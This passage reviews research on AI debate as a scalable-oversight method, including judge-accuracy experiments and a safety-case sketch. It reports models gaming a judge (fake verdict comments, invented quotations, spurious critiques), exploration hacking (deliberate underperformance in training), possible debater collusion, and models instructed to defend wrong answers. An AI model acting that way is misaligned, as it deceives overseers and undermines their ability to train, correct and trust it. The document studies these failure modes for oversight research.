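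The developer must also show that near any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small share ε of cases. UK AISI compares the debate with an imaginary process that explores every argument and counterargument and has a judge assess each one. A proof would have to show that the debate gives nearly the same answers as this process. Other evidence would have to show that the process gives correct answers even if its inputs are slightly wrong, which requires judges without large systematic errors. Developers could measure those errors on questions with known answers, but the results might not apply to other questions, and nobody knows how small the errors need to be.

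UK AISI expects random errors to average out in training, and the calculation with reversed verdicts supports this. But systematic errors by the judge, which favour one side, could let dishonest debaters win, according to work by Voudouris and colleagues cited in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, Bob won on almost every problem by writing ever longer critiques, because the judge favoured length. Further training towards an equilibrium of that game would not have made the critiques more truthful. A limit of up to 150 words stopped Bob from winning this way. The researchers think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them.

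In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested the narrower requirement that debate give a weak judge a more accurate training signal. Debate met this requirement in three of the five pairs of models they tried.

The error rate must also stay at or below ε once the agent is deployed. UK AISI proposes to keep training the agent by debate on its real tasks. The developer would have to show that the updates come often enough and reach every copy of the model. This plan doesn't work where a single mistake could be disastrous, because the agent may make a few errors before the next update.

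Finally, the developer must show that the remaining errors cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome. UK AISI assumes that each error is as harmful as possible, as though the agent were choosing its errors to sabotage the research. The developer then has to estimate how many bad actions the sabotage would need to succeed. If ε is one in a thousand and the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run, it will make ten errors on average. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in one run is below one in a million.

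A saboteur's errors, however, would not be independent. An agent that behaves perfectly in 99 runs and makes 1,000 errors in the hundredth has the same average error rate as one that makes ten errors in every run. Continued training should catch such a burst, but only if the judge recognises the errors. As an extra check, UK AISI would have a separately trained copy of the model debate the finished paper several times, and would reject the paper if it lost even one debate.

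Subtly misleading papers could pass that check without containing anything false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) argues more generally that a correct verdict does not constrain everything a transcript conveys.

The sketch itself concludes that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more broadly for departing from practice in safety-critical industries, where a safety case guides efforts to reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

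### Debaters that hold back

A trained debater might also avoid good moves on purpose. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) uses the term "exploration hacking" for an agent strategically changing what it tries during training to influence the result. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model tries, so if Bob never uses a counterargument that would have won, training can't reinforce it. In the extreme case the reward curve stays flat, which could be mistaken for convergence.

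UK AISI therefore wants "exploration guarantees", evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards. One idea is to freeze Alice and train Bob further against her. If her reward then falls sharply, the earlier training missed a stronger strategy for Bob. Wang and colleagues used a similar method on KataGo and found a large weakness, though that case did not involve deliberate concealment. Other ideas are to inspect the model's internal workings, or to train a second model to predict how much reward further exploration would add. UK AISI acknowledges that none of these yet gives a robust guarantee.

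Ryan Greenblatt argued in the comments on UK AISI's post that a complete solution would be almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. Suppose a model knows a password that people can check but would never guess. A complete solution would have to ensure that training makes the model reveal the password, along with anything else it knows that people could verify. He also doubted that developers could tell when to stop training, since he expected more training would always make the debaters somewhat better. He thought less ambitious measures could work for models of limited ability.

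Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction and her accuracy rose to about its usual peak. When the judge was weakened and Bob was told to mislead, he kept inventing errors throughout training because the judge believed him. The researchers call such instructions a relatively mild test, and they did not test a model that had learned to hide its abilities.

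The debaters might also collude to deceive the judge. One of the sketch's authors replied that a debater who keeps quiet about a flaw gives up the reward for pointing it out. An exploration guarantee would therefore provide some evidence against collusion, if anyone can obtain one. This incentive works only if training rewards the two roles separately. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, one model plays both sides and the two rewards always add up to one, so a model trained only to maximize the total would not reduce it by deliberately losing a debate.

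The author conceded that the sketch does little about collusion between the debaters and a model standing in for the human judge. Such a judge could be much less capable than the debaters, perhaps too weak to hold back strategically. Another commenter expected two superhuman debaters to compete at manipulating the judge instead of explaining difficult truths. The author was also unsure, but thought honesty had a better chance when a debate narrows to one claim at a time, because a debater can then lose over a single inconsistency and cannot bury it among other claims.

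## How often do judges of real debates reach the right answer?

Since 2018, researchers have tested image classifiers, people and language models as debate judges, and their accuracy has ranged from worse than a coin toss to above 95%. Much of that variation comes from what the judges could see or already knew. Developers who rely on debate training need judges without large systematic errors, and protocols that consult people need judges who almost never err.

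### Debates about evidence the judge cannot see

In the 2018 digit experiment, the debaters saw the whole image and the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. Even with four pixels instead of six, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. The debaters were search programs that could try out moves on the judge, so they played close to perfectly. Most of the lies that still worked were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest debater could not refute a false claim of an 8 by showing a gap in the stroke.

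Later experiments used text. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people debate reading-comprehension questions about long passages in one or two turns. According to Zachary Kenton and colleagues, the debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues gave the debaters a passage that the judge could not read. With skilled human debaters, but not with GPT-4, judges did better with a debate than with a consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer and the judge asks questions. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that stronger language models could also help weaker judges when the passage was hidden from the judge, and that more persuasive debaters helped more. The same year, Kenton and colleagues tested tasks in which the judge could see everything. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do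 Not* reports that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly on these tasks.

Hiding a passage from the judge is an imperfect way to imitate a gap in ability between judge and debaters. A judge who has not read a story may have no idea why a character left home, but one quotation can settle it. If the question is which product a chemical reaction gives, the judge can read both arguments in full and still not know who is right. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrank when judges could also read the passage, which suggests that some of the gain came from debaters finding the evidence.

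The comparison with consultancy can also make debate look better than it is. In many of these experiments, researchers told the consultant to defend the wrong answer half the time. In those cases the judge heard no argument for the right answer, whereas a debate always included one.

### Debate as a source of reward labels

Elasky and colleagues removed both advantages in May 2026. The judge saw the problem and the whole answer, and the consultant defended an answer it had produced. They used 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. In the debates, Alice solved the problem and argued for her answer, and Bob said whether he agreed and why. The judge, a weaker model, then labelled her answer right or wrong, as it would if the label were used as a reward in training.

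The labels' score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right answers and wrong ones. A judge who approved every answer from a model that is right 74% of the time would be 74% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.42. The last column shows how many percentage points higher this score was with debate than with consultancy.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
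|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

The two small differences could be due to chance. The first gain is real but depends on how the judge's instructions are worded, and a simpler prompt cut it to 7.3 points. Where debate helped, judges approved wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right ones about as often as before. For training, approving fewer wrong answers is more useful than rejecting fewer right ones, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model to repeat it.

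Elasky and colleagues found that the successful pairs differed from the others in that Bob could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could alone, and the judge checked what Bob said instead of just summarising it. In a review of correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. The three judges that benefited from debate checked in at least 91% of debates. With only five pairs to compare, this explanation is plausible but not established.

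Almost all the benefit came from Bob's first statement. Removing the rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in the successful pairs. In the theorems, by contrast, a debate gets its power from many rounds.

### Do people and models judge alike?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, measured judges' beliefs before and after the debate. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments. One pair was about whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. Neither debater had a text that the judge could not see.

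The study divided 507 human participants among five conditions. Each judged a single topic, and about half began with a false belief about it. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the ordinary debate condition. In the consultancy condition, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The percentages for debate match a group of 92 people, 38 of whom were right before the debate and 53 after. The 95% confidence interval around 57.6% is then about 47% to 68%. The improvement is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is not clearly better than guessing. The group also happened to start below 50%, so the true gain may be smaller than 16 points.

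Language models judged the same kind of debates without any instruction about what to believe:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall are statistically significant. It is hard to judge the title's contrast between people and models from this table, because the models already knew most of the answers. A judge that starts at 93% can improve by at most 7 percentage points, while its accuracy has much more room to fall.

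The researchers tried to even this out by instructing each model to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic, which brought starting accuracy close to 50%. Debate then raised accuracy by about 10 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7 for GPT-4o, but made no significant difference for the other three large models. When Claude Sonnet 4 was given a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debate. A model told to hold a false belief may be following its instructions more than weighing the arguments, so it is not a good stand-in for a person who is sincerely mistaken.

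More confident people were right more often. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, 61.3% of judgments made after a debate were right, but this rose to 74% among people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time. Discussing the debate in a group did not make people more accurate than they already were after reading it.

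### Should the experts argue or try to agree?

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, compared debate with a procedure based on mediation. In this procedure, two strong models that disagree look for the point their disagreement depends on, and either may adopt the other's answer. A weaker judge then reads the exchange. The test used 620 difficult questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and the small Gemma-3-4B.

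| Procedure | Judge's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who never interact | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Judges seem to do much better with a debate than with no help, but most of that gain probably comes from narrowing a multiple-choice question to two answers. Tossing a coin between the debaters' answers would have scored 50%, but judges scored only between 32.6% and 44.3% after debates on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields.

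The score for disagreement resolution is weak evidence of the judge's ability, because the two models reached agreement at least 96% of the time and GPT-4o-mini then accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Always taking the more accurate model's answer in each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than the procedure did. GPT-4o changed sides in 86% of its turns, and in 36% of its turns it switched from the right answer to the wrong one.

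Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably, but a sceptic cannot take this for granted. If a dishonest model keeps defending a false answer and the honest one concedes, the judge sees two experts agreeing on that answer.

These results conflict with those of Elasky and colleagues less than they first appear to. The judges that gained nothing from debate in the programming tests included another model with four billion parameters, and Jiang and colleagues found that the advantage of disagreement resolution disappeared with stronger judges. The tasks also differ, since a judge can trace a program on the input that Bob says will break it but cannot as easily check a claim about an unfamiliar field. Bob could also agree with Alice in the programming tests, whereas in this debate one model always had to keep defending a wrong answer.

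### A model that questions another model

In another set of experiments, from *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), one model defends its answer while a weaker model questions it. The paper calls the questioner a verifier, although the questioner follows no fixed rules and can be wrong like any other judge. The defender gives an answer with three to five supporting claims. On each turn, for up to 12 turns, the questioner accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges its weakest claim. An answer passes if the questioner accepts it and the defender never changed it.

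*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, published by Sedoc and his co-authors in September 2026, tested this on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. It separates the results by whether the first answer was right. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures using the earlier formula for a single win, gives the probability that an accepted answer is right for someone who starts at even odds.

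| Test | Defender and questioner | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Probability right after acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 101 of 151 | 7 of 47 | 0.82 |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 83 of 153 | 2 of 45 | 0.92 |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 109 of 190 | 3 of 8 | 0.60 |
| Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 24 of 96 | 134 of 417 | 0.44 |
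| Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 158 of 215 | 110 of 298 | 0.67 |

The third row rests on only eight wrong answers. In the fourth, the questioner accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, though the difference could be chance. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate at all. Given this and the debates that did worse than a coin toss, weak judges seem to be actively misled on Humanity's Last Exam.

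The numbers also vary between reports. In May, Sedoc and colleagues reported that Haiku accepted 77% of Sonnet's answers on GPQA and that 84.2% of those were right. The September figures for the same pair are 55% and 93.5%. A stricter questioner accepts fewer answers, but more of the ones it accepts are right, so each figure is hard to interpret without the other.

A simpler method did about as well, though it took eight model calls instead of about three. Sonnet answered each question eight times, and the method checked whether all the answers matched. They matched on 72% of questions, and Sonnet was right on 91.5% of those. The two signals catch partly different errors, and on the 107 questions where both were positive, Sonnet was right 96.3% of the time.

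The September paper also tested deliberate deception by giving Sonnet the right answer and telling it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 false defences (6.1%), and 18 (9.1%) when Sonnet also knew that its questioner was a smaller model. These rates are lower than the 7 in 47 (14.9%) for sincere mistakes, probably because the deception test covered every question, including easy ones, while sincere mistakes come mostly from questions that are hard for the questioner too. A deceptive model that could choose its questions would probably succeed much more often.

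### What happens as the gap in ability grows?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had many models play both judge and debater, and gave each a separate rating for each role. They used Elo ratings, as in chess. If the judge's rating is J and the debaters' is D, the judge's chance of winning is

1/(1 + 10^((D − J)/400)).

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers they prefer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people may get wrong because of common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were not harder to judge. This is encouraging for debate, but on one of the other three question sets, ability made little difference in either role.

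The researchers also estimated the chance of success when a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed. For a final gap of 400 points, enough for the stronger model to win about ten votes in eleven, they estimated a 51.7% chance with debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% with their other three tests, which include finding hidden flaws in computer code and stopping a simulated AI from escaping.

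Elasky and colleagues mention that debate had the highest success rate of the four tests. But a judge who picks a debater at random succeeds half the time, whereas random play almost never succeeds in the other tests. Debate's 51.7% is barely better than having no oversight, and Engels and colleagues find that the estimate settles near 50% as the gap widens. The 51.7% was estimated from straight lines fitted to the ratings of models available in early 2025, not measured in debates across such a gap. When a question was based on an article, the judge also had no access to it, so part of the gap was again one of information.

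### Debaters trained to win

In all the experiments since 2025 described so far, the debaters followed instructions in a prompt and had not been trained on the judge's verdicts. Debaters trained on thousands of verdicts learn which arguments a particular judge will accept, and this can make the judge less accurate as the debaters improve.

In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, in which one model learned to play both Alice and Bob, the judge alone solved 66.7% of the test problems. When the researchers trained Alice without a critic, her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she was learning to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her answers contained comments that posed as the judge's own verdict. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

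With Bob in the game, this behaviour did not develop, and the judge stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded her for true answers. The two-point gain from adding Bob is modest, but accuracy also stayed near its peak. That matters more to a developer without an answer key, who could not tell when to stop training.

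Bob's tactics were less encouraging. He learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped, but also to quibble about the wording of the problem. When the researchers weakened the judge by not letting it reason before answering, Bob invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the question. Giving Alice a rebuttal helped with this weaker judge, although it had made no difference with the normal one. This may be why Elasky and colleagues found rebuttals useless with judges that could check an objection themselves.

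A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in 2026 had a worse result. Alice's accuracy rose, but Bob increasingly won with spurious criticisms. Kenton and colleagues think the task explains the difference. The model in the Wells experiment could already solve most of the problems, so the researchers limited how much it could reason, and it had little left to learn except how to persuade the judge.

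In 2024, Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters on two-choice reading questions and found that judges became more accurate. In 2026, Dewi Gould and colleagues instead generated several speeches and kept the best, which takes less compute than training. Adding a critic helped, but improving the critic this way added little.

### How close are these judges to the ones in the theorems?

Most of the theorems assume that the verdict on the last small claim is correct. In Li and colleagues' repeated debates, random errors in even 1% of those verdicts can make an honest Alice lose. None of the judges described here has shown an error rate that low. GPT-5.4-mini accepted false answers at the lowest rate, 2 of 45, but with so few cases its true rate could be as high as 15%. It also failed to accept 46% of the correct answers.

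The human judges were wrong 42% of the time after a debate. If each judge had a 57.6% chance of being right on every question, and judges erred independently, a majority vote would need about 230 judges to be right 99% of the time. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so even 230 might not be enough.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because these judges assessed whole answers. In the theorems, the debate first narrows the dispute to something small, and people may judge much more reliably whether one paper supports a claim than whether a field of research does. Guan and Hou did use a judge for the small claims in their trained prover-estimator debates. The judge was a pair of language models that checked each claim several times and took a majority vote, but its verdicts were still too noisy to train on. The sub-claims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support,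 so the judge was answering poor questions.

### Could any of these experiments have caught an obfuscated argument?

Researchers can detect an obfuscated argument, in which neither debater can find the error, only if they know that the answer in a lost debate was wrong, that Bob knew it was wrong, and that he could not locate the mistake. None of these experiments recorded all three. Guan and Hou say they had no measure of obfuscation, and their debates were too shallow for it to arise in its usual form.

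Elasky and colleagues argue that the problem does not directly apply to their protocol, which is structured differently from the one in the theory. In their experiment Bob could simply say that he disagreed, and on the successful pairs the judge's accuracy was close to his. An honest Bob could therefore still win with a suspicion he had not explained. But a judge who accepts such a suspicion relies on Bob's honesty, because a dishonest Bob could claim to suspect any correct answer.

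The nearest thing to evidence is that Bob improved slowly when Kenton and colleagues rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth. They suspect the judge was the reason, but Bob may also have known that some solutions were wrong without being able to show where. The experiment did not test which explanation was right.
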